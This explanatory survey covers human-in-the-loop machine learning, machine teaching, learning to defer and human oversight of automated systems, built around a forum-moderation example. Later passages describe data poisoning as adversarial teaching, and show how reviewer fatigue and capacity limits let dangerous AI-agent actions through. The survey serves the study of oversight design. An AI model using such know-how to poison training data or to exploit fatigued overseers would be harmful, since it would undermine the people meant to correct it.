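# Human-in-the-loop and machine-teaching designs for keeping people in control of learning systems

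## What human-in-the-loop and machine teaching mean

A human-in-the-loop design gives a person a set role in training or running a machine-learning model, so that the system cannot complete some step without that person's input. The person may label an example, correct an output or approve an action. In machine teaching, someone who knows the goal chooses the examples, features, rules or explanations that the learning algorithm gets. Mathematicians also use the term for the problem of finding the best training set for a known goal. Developers rely on people in these roles in content moderation, medicine, robotics and the training of language models. Regulators, including those behind the European Union's AI Act, expect human overseers to limit the harm such systems do. The person's control depends on what they can steer, notice and still undo.

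### How a model learns from labelled examples

Suppose the moderator of a gaming forum wants a filter for threatening messages. She marks two thousand old messages as threats or not, and a learning algorithm searches for a formula that reproduces her marks. In a simple filter, the formula gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. All weights start at zero, so at first every message scores 0.5. The algorithm raises the weights of a message's words a little when a threat scores too low and lowers them when a harmless message scores too high. After many passes through the messages, "kill" has a large weight and "thanks" a negative one, and the filter can score messages that nobody has marked. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers instead of one weight per word, and they take context into account,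 but training still works by reducing the difference between the model's output and the desired output.

The algorithm receives only the moderator's marks, not her idea of a threat. If her messages include many death threats but no players warning that "the last boss will kill you", the filter will hide those warnings. It will also let through "I know which school your son goes to", because it hasn't learned to associate any of those words with threats.

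She can try to close this gap at several points. Before training, she decides which messages to collect and labels them. She can name a feature, meaning a property the algorithm should take into account, such as whether a message mentions a place where the recipient can be found. She can write a rule that bypasses learning, such as one that hides any message containing a street address. She can demonstrate the task by handling complaints for an afternoon while the system records her decisions for a model to imitate. If the system also drafts warnings to offenders, she can rank two drafts, and training will push the model towards the sort she prefers. Once the filter is running, she can approve its decisions before they take effect, monitor them, or take over and do the work herself.

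These inputs carry different kinds of knowledge. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 non-programmers built personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing rules and describing what they wanted to a language model. Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment on sight but could not define it. They preferred rules for particular topics or events, and written descriptions when their preferences were general and fairly clear.

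### Who leads the training

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field by who controls the learning process. The system controls it in active learning, the person does in machine teaching, and the two do so in close exchange in interactive machine learning.

An active learner selects the unlabelled messages whose labels should improve it most, often those it scores closest to 0.5, for the moderator to label. The filter updates with her labels, and the process repeats. This saves her from marking hundreds of messages that the filter already gets right, but it also limits her to the messages the algorithm selects. The filter may be confidently wrong about the message about the son's school, scoring it close to 0, and a procedure that selects only uncertain cases will not show it to her.

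In interactive machine learning, the moderator labels a few messages or adds a keyword, soon sees how the filter now sorts the queue, and responds. She also decides when the filter is good enough for her to stop. In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) call the process co-adaptive because the user changes along with the model, and say it is open to people with no background in machine learning.

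*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), from Microsoft Research, makes the fullest early case for machine teaching. It starts by criticising how companies build models. In its account, someone with a problem writes labelling guidelines and sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for others to label, then finds that the guidelines were wrong and starts again. Specialists choose the algorithm, engineers adjust the features, and one round takes weeks. When the model breaks months later, the people who understood it may have left. In the worst case, it keeps running while nobody can tell whether it works and nobody wants to be responsible for turning it off.

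Their alternative puts the person who knows the subject in charge and hides the optimisation from her, much as a programming language hides the processor from a programmer. When a filter makes mistakes, she has two main remedies. She adds a feature if the existing features can't distinguish two messages, or adds labelled examples if the features suffice but the filter was trained on too few cases.

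The moderator also needs a way to change her mind. Simard and colleagues give the example of a teacher who is defining a category of web pages about gardening, and who at first includes botanical gardens but later decides they don't belong. With plain labels, the teacher has to find and relabel every page about botanical gardens. If the teacher had made botanical gardens a sub-concept from the start, changing one decision would update all of those pages. The moderator will face the same problem with mock threats between friends in the middle of a game. If she has labelled them as a separate group, she can include or exclude the whole group at once.

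Simard and colleagues wanted more people to be able to build models and did not argue for machine teaching on safety grounds. They concede that an expert who tunes the optimisation by hand will always get better performance. The case for machine teaching as a means of control is an inference from its design, which lets the person who knows what a threat is decide what the filter learns from, without going through labellers and engineers.

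Usage is looser than this three-way division suggests. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, treat all three arrangements as interactive machine learning. They distinguish them by who picks the example and who labels it: the computer picks and the person labels, the person does both, or training combines these two approaches.

### In the loop and on the loop

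*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three meanings of "human in the loop" into current systems. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is a person who must authorise a consequential act. In machine learning, the human is a person whose responses become training data. The user of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, can now have all three roles. The user approves the agent's actions, has to catch its mistakes, and may supply data for its next version.

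Using "human in the loop" for so many different roles causes confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that computer scientists apply the phrase both to an annotator who answers an active learner's queries and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The paper proposes distinguishing such roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process produces no result without her contribution, and on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while she watches and can intervene.

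The moderator can be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others. If the filter can only propose to suspend an account and she must confirm it, she is in the loop for suspensions. If it hides messages by itself and she can restore them, she is on the loop for hiding. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between "suspend if she approves" and "suspend in ten minutes unless she objects", though a well-known scale of levels of automation places approval and a timed veto on adjacent steps. While the moderator is asleep, for example, the filter suspends nobody under the first rule but everyone on its list under the second.

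Someone on the loop may watch the system live, review a log at the end of the week, or set limits in advance, such as a rule that the filter may never hide a message addressed to the moderators. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examines delayed review, in which tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve later answers but comes too late for the student who got a wrong one. Delayed review can still prevent a mistake if the action waits for it. For example, if the forum holds a day's suspensions until the moderator has gone through them, she can stop any of them.

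Being in the loop is not necessarily the safer position, because a gate guarantees that a person acts but she may do so without judging the case. A moderator who clicks "suspend" on every proposal still satisfies the definition. Baum and Laux therefore treat the causal position only as a description; effective oversight also requires capacity, information and authority.

### Direction, detection and correction

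Control over a learning system has three parts. Direction is getting the model to learn or do what the person intends. Detection is noticing that the model is wrong or about to do harm. Correction is stopping, overriding or changing the model in time and with lasting effect. Detection and correction closely match the definition of human oversight proposed in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Under that definition, one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it.

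An intervention can come in time without having a lasting effect, or the reverse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist fixing an error in one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. When the moderator restores a wrongly hidden warning about the last boss, she helps one player, but the filter will hide the next such warning unless her decision goes back into training. Retraining the filter, however, doesn't help someone who has already read a threat.

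| Pattern | What the moderator does | Part of control intended |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Labels the messages the algorithm picks | Direction |
| Interactive machine learning | Gives input, inspects the updated filter, responds | Direction, and detection during training |
| Machine teaching | Chooses examples, features, rules and sub-concepts | Direction |
| Demonstration | Handles cases herself as a model to imitate | Direction |
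| Ranking | Picks the better of two drafted warnings | Direction |
| Deferral (the model hands a case to a person) | Decides the messages that the filter passes to her | Correction; the filter has to do the detecting |
| Approval | Confirms or refuses each suspension | Detection and correction |
| Monitoring | Watches the filter's decisions or reads its log | Detection |
| Takeover | Switches the filter off and works by hand | Correction |

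Most training patterns address direction, and most patterns for a running system address the other two parts. A design can succeed at one part and fail at the others. A moderator may teach a filter well but be unable to see what it hides, or she may see every error in a log but have no authority to act on them. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

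### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes the best-known argument that detection and correction will fail when people need them most. The paper predates modern machine learning and discusses process plants and flight decks, where designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

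Taking over from automation requires skill, and skills decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must step in, so the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

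The operator also does not know the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes the controls in response to an alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge considered monitoring just as problematic. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is a deeper difficulty, which she called an impossible task. The designers installed the computer because it decides faster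 than a person and weighs more factors, so the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to reject them.

Her remedies add expense or slow the process. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a person must follow a system's decisions in detail, the system should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically inefficient. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

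This reasoning rests on a modest number of studies, and some of it applies poorly to a forum. The moderator has no delicate motor skill to lose, her queue may be busy enough to hold her attention, and she can pause the filter without much harm, unlike a pilot in the air. The point about knowledge applies better, because after a year of reading only what the filter shows her, she may no longer know how people on the forum threaten each other. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed case studies from three areas of technology and found that reliability and speed had improved while the ironies remained. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. They expect long use to erode the abilities that oversight requires, but describe the evidence for agents as emerging.

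### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias can both lead a person to miss a problem even when the evidence is available. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as including both acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem because no warning appeared.

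For the moderator, complacency means that she stops opening the log after three hundred correct decisions. Automation bias can affect her even when she checks. She opens the thread, sees that the "threat" is a quoted song lyric, and suspends the account anyway because the filter scored it 0.97. She may also read a message about somebody's school and let it pass because the filter raised no flag. In that case, complacency and automation bias are hard for an observer to tell apart, because careless reading and deference to the filter produce the same miss. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had typically studied the two separately, and offered a single account of both based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

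People who answer one permission request after another can develop a related problem, approval fatigue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this in users of AI agents who repeatedly approve prompts so that the work can continue. A lighter workload might get a complacent moderator to open the log again, but it would probably do less for one who has read the thread and still trusts the score over her own reading.

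## How far a teacher can direct a learner in theory

To study how far a teacher can direct a learner, theorists count the labelled examples a person must supply before the learner learns the intended rule. The number depends heavily on who picks the examples.

### Two examples against fourteen

*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* gives the example of a shopper who teaches a robot which car prices are acceptable. Prices run from $10,000 to $30,000 in whole dollars, and the shopper will pay up to $19,000. The robot is programmed with the assumption that there is a ceiling, but not with any information about where it is. Each possible ceiling is a hypothesis, and the version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples so far. It starts with about 20,000 ceilings. If the shopper marks $25,000 as unacceptable, that rules out every ceiling of $25,000 or more.

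An active learner does best here with a binary search. It first queries $20,000, the middle price, and the answer "unacceptable" removes the upper half of the version space. It then queries $15,000 and continues halving what remains, taking 14 queries to isolate $19,000. The shopper can identify the same ceiling with two examples, by marking $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable, because only one ceiling fits both.

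A teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) estimate that learning a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes around 1,000 examples picked at random, around 10 queries from an active learner, or two examples from a teacher. Reducing the error to one in a million would take about 20 queries, but still only two examples from a teacher.

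The active learner is slower because it must ask without knowing the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, express this in bits, where one bit means halving the version space. A learner can ask a lopsided question that might remove three quarters of the possibilities, but the answer will more often remove only one quarter, and on average no question yields more than one bit. A teacher knows the answer in advance and can choose an example sure to remove most of the version space, as the shopper's second example does when it removes 11,000 ceilings and leaves one.

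Now suppose the shopper distrusts very cheap cars and accepts only prices from $1,260 to $1,360, on a scale from $500 to $1,500. Four examples are enough to define this range: $1,259 and $1,361 are unacceptable, and $1,260 and $1,360 are acceptable. The active learner needs 26 queries, and it uses the first 14 to find an acceptable price. It tries the midpoint, then the quarter points, then finer divisions until it reaches a price near $1,312. By then it has ruled out $1,250 and $1,375, so it needs six more queries to find each end of the range.

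This blind search gets longer as the range gets narrower. If the range is about as small as the permitted error, the active learner loses its advantage over random sampling. The school message from the forum poses the same difficulty, because threats of that kind may make up a tiny share of the queue, and an algorithm with no example of one can find them only by luck. A moderator who supplies a single example makes the search unnecessary, even if she could not say where the category begins and ends.

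### Why the best teacher never needs more examples

A target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that uniquely identifies it. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defined the term for a whole class of possible targets, as the number needed for the hardest one. Their definition requires that only the target fit the examples. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* relaxes this by letting other hypotheses remain in the version space if their error is within a small amount ε of the best one's. The active-learning label complexity is the number of answered queries an active learner needs to reach the same precision.

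The teaching dimension can never exceed the active-learning label complexity. Suppose an active learner reaches the required precision after *n* queries. The queries and the person's answers form a set of *n* labelled examples, and every hypothesis that fits them meets that precision. A teacher who knew the target could have provided that set at the start, so the smallest sufficient set has at most *n* examples.

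How many examples a teacher can save depends on the kind of rule being taught. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) considers rules that require some combination of yes-or-no features, such as "names a place, addresses one person and contains no joke". With six features, a perfect teacher can convey any such rule in at most seven examples, while an active learner needs between 10 and 64 queries. A learner that gets random examples needs 96 to have a 95% chance of an error no greater than 10%.

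Even a perfect teacher needs many examples to teach some rules. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, and the learner's hypotheses are that exactly one of them belongs to a spammer or that none does. To teach that a particular account is a spammer's, the moderator labels that account. To teach that there is no spammer, she has to clear all 1,000, because each cleared account eliminates only one hypothesis. Goldman and Kearns proved that in cases this extreme, only one hypothesis is hard to teach, and each of the others needs just one example. They also showed that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

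### Teachers who never finish

These results assume the best possible teacher. A shopper who gives only acceptable prices, such as $19,000, $14,500 and $12,250, labels everything correctly but still leaves every ceiling from $19,000 to $30,000 in the version space. No number of further acceptable prices will help. Another shopper may stop after one example, believing the robot has understood, and many online workers who tried the task did stop too soon. When a person alone chooses the examples, there is therefore no upper limit on the number needed in the worst case.

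*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* proposes a simple safeguard against poor teaching. The person may first choose examples, up to the teaching dimension. The algorithm then requests labels to narrow the remaining version space until it reaches the required precision. If the person taught perfectly, the algorithm needs no more labels. If none of her examples helped, the total is the teaching dimension plus the number of labels active learning needs alone. The teaching dimension never exceeds that number, so the total is at most twice what active learning needs alone.

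| Who chooses the examples | Price ceiling | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect teacher | 2 | 4 |
| The algorithm | 14 | 26 |
| A poor teacher alone | No limit | No limit |
| A poor teacher, then the algorithm | At most 16 | At most 30 |

The guarantee covers badly chosen examples but not wrong labels. If the shopper mistakenly marks $19,000 as unacceptable, the algorithm removes her true ceiling from the version space, and neither of them can restore it under these rules. The counts also don't reflect that thinking up a good example takes more effort than answering a question about one.

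### Choosing data to produce a model

Real learners rarely keep a list of surviving hypotheses. They adjust weights, as the moderator's filter does, and end up with a single model. Zhu and colleagues state the teaching problem for any such learner as two optimisations, one inside the other:

minimise ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² + η|D| over training sets D, where θ̂ = A(D)

Here θ\* is the target model, A is the learning algorithm, and θ̂ is the model that A produces from the training set D. The inner optimisation is ordinary training, where the learner fits its model to the data. In the outer optimisation, the teacher looks for data that will bring the trained model close to the target. The term η|D| adds a penalty of η for each example. A more general version allows any measure of the teacher's dissatisfaction in place of the distance, and any measure of effort in place of the number of examples. The teaching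 dimension is a special case of this version.

A teacher who already has the target model still needs to train the learner if she cannot transfer the model directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but can teach a student only by choosing which rocks to show. They compare the training set to a coded message that the learning algorithm decodes, so the right training set depends on the algorithm.

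The best example for a teacher to give can depend on exactly how the learner works. For instance, a teacher may want a learner to acquire the rule *y* = *x*, which has a slope of 1. The learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero. From a single example (*x*, *y*) it computes a slope of *xy*/(*x*² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If λ is 1, the truthful example (1, 1) produces a slope of only 1/2, while the false example (1, 2) produces exactly 1. A teacher who cares only about the resulting model will therefore give a false label. But if the teacher thinks λ is 1 when it is really 2, the false example produces a slope of 2/3, which is still wrong.

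The formula also applies to a teacher who means harm. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a training set to make the resulting model do what the attacker wants, keeping the changes small to avoid notice. Zhu and colleagues write this as the same problem, with the attacker's goal as θ\* and the size of the alteration as the cost. In one of their cases, an attacker sends emails designed to shift the threshold of a spam filter that keeps adapting to new mail. On the forum, if the filter learned from players' reports, a group of players could teach it to hide a rival's harmless messages. Anyone who can choose a learner's data can direct it, so the moderator's control also depends on keeping others from choosing that data. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the mathematics defensively as well, to identify the training examples an attacker would most likely have altered so that an analyst can check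 them.

### What the teacher has to know

The shopper knows her ceiling to the dollar, but few teachers know their target this precisely. Simard and colleagues point out that people who could state the rule they apply would write it as a program and would not need machine learning. The moderator can answer queries because she recognises a threat when she sees one. Perfect teaching would also require her to choose the most efficient examples, which lie on either side of a boundary she can't locate.

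A filter that gives each word a weight separates messages with a linear boundary. Zhu and colleagues note that two examples can teach such a boundary, however many features there are, to a learner that places it as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The two examples must be mirror images of each other across the boundary. To construct them, the moderator would already have to know the correct weight of every word, and the resulting "messages" might contain fractions of words. If she can only choose from real messages, she will usually need more than two.

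The learner must also be able to represent the target. Suppose the forum requires moderators to sign their official messages, and the filter should flag signed messages from ordinary members and unsigned messages from moderators. The filter has two features, "signed" and "from a moderator", and should flag a message when exactly one of them holds. No pair of weights can do this, because if each feature alone pushes the score over the cut-off, both together push it further over. More labels won't help, but adding a third feature, "signed and from a moderator", with a large negative weight solves the problem. Simard and colleagues use the abstract form of this problem to show why a teacher needs to be able to add features.

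Teachers can be wrong about how the learner learns, and some mistakes increase the learner's error far more than others. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, analysed a learner that scores every hypothesis and lowers the score whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by up to 10% either way, the learner's final error is at most about 1.2 times the intended one. But if the teacher misjudges how sharply the learner lowers its scores, then however small the mistake, there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time, no better than guessing. They found that this happens mostly because the teacher relies on a calculation of the learner's progress and so stops at the wrong point. They recommend measuring the actual progress instead.

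A learner may also make mistakes when checking examples against hypotheses. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, observe that the classical theory assumes perfect checking, which neither people nor language models manage. If a learner discards every hypothesis that seems not to fit, one mistake can permanently eliminate the right one. They tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to a minimum. The target was "multiples of *k*", where *k* was one of five primes from 5 to 17, and the teacher gave the model a single number divisible by *k* but by none of the other four. Logically, any such number is enough to identify *k*, but some misled the model more than half the time and a few misled it every time. The failure rate stayed below 10% for numbers on which the model seldom made division errors.

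Stronger models check divisibility almost perfectly, so these failure rates apply only to a weak learner on a task chosen to expose its weakness. More generally, a learner that counts how often each hypothesis fits the examples, and picks the one with the highest count, can make an error and still choose correctly. Telle and colleagues proved that extra examples never hurt such a learner, provided that it errs less than half the time and equally often on every hypothesis.

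A teacher's accurate picture of the learner can become outdated when somebody else teaches it too. Mirenzi and Admoni imagine a household robot that several family members teach to lay a table. One of them corrects the position of the mug, and another, who was not there, later teaches the same position again. In their simulations, teaching took about 0.8 rounds per dimension of the task when the teacher had up-to-date knowledge of the learner, and 1.6 when the learner chose its own queries. With four teachers taking turns, unaware of each other's lessons, it took 1.1 rounds. This fell to about 0.95 when the robot began each teacher's turn by demonstrating something it had learned in the meantime. The demonstrations also helped when 101 people taught a simulated robot, but the effects were small.

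The remedies in these studies both show the teacher what the learner has learned. Devidze and colleagues would have the teacher test the learner, and Mirenzi and Admoni have the learner report to the teacher. Directing a learner thus depends on checking what it has learned during training, since a teacher who can't see this has to guess when to stop and what to teach next.

### Teaching as engineering

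Simard and colleagues use "machine teaching" in a different sense, to mean research that makes the teacher more productive. They measure success by the human effort required, such as time and maintenance. Their teacher works out what she wants the system to learn while teaching it, as in the gardening example, and can provide features and sub-concepts as well as labels.

They describe the work as a loop. As long as the model can fit all the labels so far, the teacher searches a large pool of unlabelled examples for one that the model gets wrong, labels it and adds it to the training set. Once the model can no longer fit everything, she looks for the reason, which may be a labelling mistake. If it isn't, she adds a feature, trains a smaller model to serve as one, or changes how the concepts relate, for instance by declaring two categories mutually exclusive. She can also mark cases that are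 too ambiguous to label as "don't care" so that nobody wastes effort on them. A version history stores every step, so she can return to an earlier state if a change makes things worse.

The teacher's searches replace the blind search of active learning. Simard and colleagues give the example of someone who is building a recipe classifier, searches for "source of proteins" and discovers that insect recipes exist. They expect random sampling, and sampling the cases the model is least sure of, to help little in finding such rare clusters. This agrees with the analysis of the narrow price range, but the theorem about teaching and active learning does not cover the rest of their method. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* restricts the teacher to examples and labels, leaves features to future work, and holds the target fixed. None of these works gives a comparable guarantee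 for a teacher who adds features and changes her mind about the target.

The case for the engineering approach is therefore practical. In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (2019), Ramos, Ng and colleagues gave subject experts office materials and had people play the learning system, so that software wouldn't limit what the teachers could express. The teachers conveyed more than labels and judged the learner by more than its predictions. In *Interactive machine teaching* (2020), Ramos, Meek and colleagues then built a teaching environment on these principles and observed people without machine-learning expertise using it. They argue that the approach makes models easier to debug because the models' parts have meaning for the teacher. Observing teachers can show that they want to teach with more than labels, but not that their models turn out better.

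Simard and colleagues acknowledge that powerful algorithms may serve better than a teacher where labelled data is practically unlimited, as in speech recognition. They also leave open how the teacher should decide that a model is good enough and how she should find its errors efficiently. The second question matters most for the moderator, because her filter may fit every label she has given it and still let through the message about the son's school. The loop will correct that error only if she thinks to search for messages about schools.

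## When a machine should ask or defer, in theory

If the filter passed the moderator the messages it was likely to get wrong, she would not need to think of searching for messages about schools. To defer in this way, the filter has to estimate its own errors instead of relying on her to find them.

### The reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to give an answer. In the usual form of the rule, rejecting a case counts as a fixed fraction *c* of a mistake. If *c* is 0.2, rejecting five cases is as bad as getting one wrong. Suppose the filter gives a message probability *p* of being a threat. Hiding the message is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and showing it is one with probability *p*. The filter should decline to decide if both probabilities are greater than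 *c*.

With *c* at 0.2, the filter hides messages that score above 0.8, shows those that score below 0.2 and rejects the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the filter only has to put each message on the correct side of each threshold. Lowering *c* widens the middle band, so the filter makes fewer mistakes but rejects more messages.

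Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a case. It may be ambiguous, like a death threat that could be a joke between friends, or novel, meaning unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity. The message about the son's school is novel but scores close to 0, so the rule misses it, as does an active learner that asks only about uncertain cases. To catch it, the filter would need a separate measure of how much a message differs from the training examples.

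### Comparing the model with the person

A fixed penalty for deferring implies that the person is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the person's expected loss on each case and called the method learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is the special case where that loss is constant. In their example, a model that looks for melanoma is often wrong about tumours without pigment. The reject option would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

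Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all mistakes count equally: the model should defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. Since reviews also take time, they allow for an added cost of asking. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) likewise writes the cost of deferral as a charge for the expert's mistakes plus a fixed fee. For a case *x*, the rule is then:

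defer if (model's expected error on *x*) > (person's expected error on *x*) + (cost of review)

Suppose the filter has a 12% chance of misjudging a certain kind of message and the moderator has a 5% chance. Suppose also that she would accept four more mistakes per hundred messages to be spared reading them. Adding 4 points for the burden of reading to her 5% error gives deferral a total of 9 points, less than the filter's 12, so the filter should defer. If overload raises her error to 10%, the total rises to 14 points and the filter should classify the message itself. The two options are equal when her error is 8%.

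A person who is worse than the model on average can still be worth asking about the cases she judges well. Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending. They simulated a decision-maker with information that the model lacked, then reversed 30% of its judgements about younger defendants, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the model learned to defer more often on older defendants, whom the decision-maker judged reliably.

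Mozannar and Sontag show that a simple model can make better use of its limited capacity when it is trained together with the rule for deferring to a person. The alternative is to train the most accurate model possible, estimate the person's reliability separately, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the moderator is excellent at recognising jokes between regulars but poor at recognising coded threats. A simple filter trained on everything may be mediocre at both, but one whose training accounts for her strengths can ignore the jokes and concentrate on the threats. In 200 simulated tasks of this type, joint training raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the separate approach.

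The advantage of joint training was much smaller on real text. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and simulated a moderator who made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. Joint training reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the separate approach.

The same experiment also revealed a disparity that the accuracy figures did not show. The researchers simulated a moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets, then measured how much more often harmless tweets in the first group were wrongly flagged. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the moderator alone, but it rose to 0.45 when the separate approach divided the work between them, nearly doubling the classifier's disparity. Evaluating how a deferral system treats people therefore requires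 measuring the errors of the whole system, which can differ greatly from those of its parts.

### Reviewers with limited capacity

Every case the filter passes to the moderator adds to the moderator's queue, so in practice the deferral rule helps to cause the overload that came from outside in the worked example.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model the resulting delay. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, a deferred post waits in a queue, and a harmful post can keep doing damage while it waits. For each new post, their algorithm estimates the loss from leaving the decision to the machine, based partly on how long people will keep viewing the post. It weighs this loss against the delay that another review would impose on other posts, which it judges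 by the number of similar posts already waiting. It might therefore send a post to a reviewer when few similar posts are waiting, but leave the same post to the machine when many are.

Reviewing a type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may prevent more harm than reviewing a borderline type whose posts are all much alike, so the posts most worth reviewing are not always those with middling scores. Lykouris and Weng also prove that if posts stay visible for 100 times as long, the average excess loss from using only the machine, or from sending every post to people, can grow about a hundredfold. Under their rule, it grows at most about tenfold.

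Deferral also affects what the model learns, because the reviewers' decisions become its training data and it gets no labels for the cases it doesn't defer. A filter that misclassifies a type of message with high confidence may never receive the labels that would correct it. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm therefore reserves one place in the review queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions, even if reviewing that post wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile.

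Their reviewers may be slow but never make mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Because each deferral affects the person's accuracy on all later ones, the algorithm has to plan for the whole session. It may handle a moderately difficult case itself so that the person is less tired for a harder one.

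On four sets of images, this method scored about 1 to 3 points higher than methods that assume constant human accuracy. The score averages accuracy over different divisions of labour, and the people were simulated. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They applied this curve to images of colon tissue, and their method again did best. This supports the assumption that accuracy falls with workload, but does not show that the algorithm would help real radiologists.

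Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same idea to people who approve the actions of AI agents. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score and escalates it to a reviewer if the score reaches a threshold. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

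Turan ran this model on 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Of these, 83 needed approval or blocking. If the guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead without review, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
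|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two thirds. Raising capacity helps about as much as choosing the right share to escalate. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating the best share instead of everything cuts the percentage of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity while still escalating everything cuts it to 39%, and doing both cuts it to 22%.

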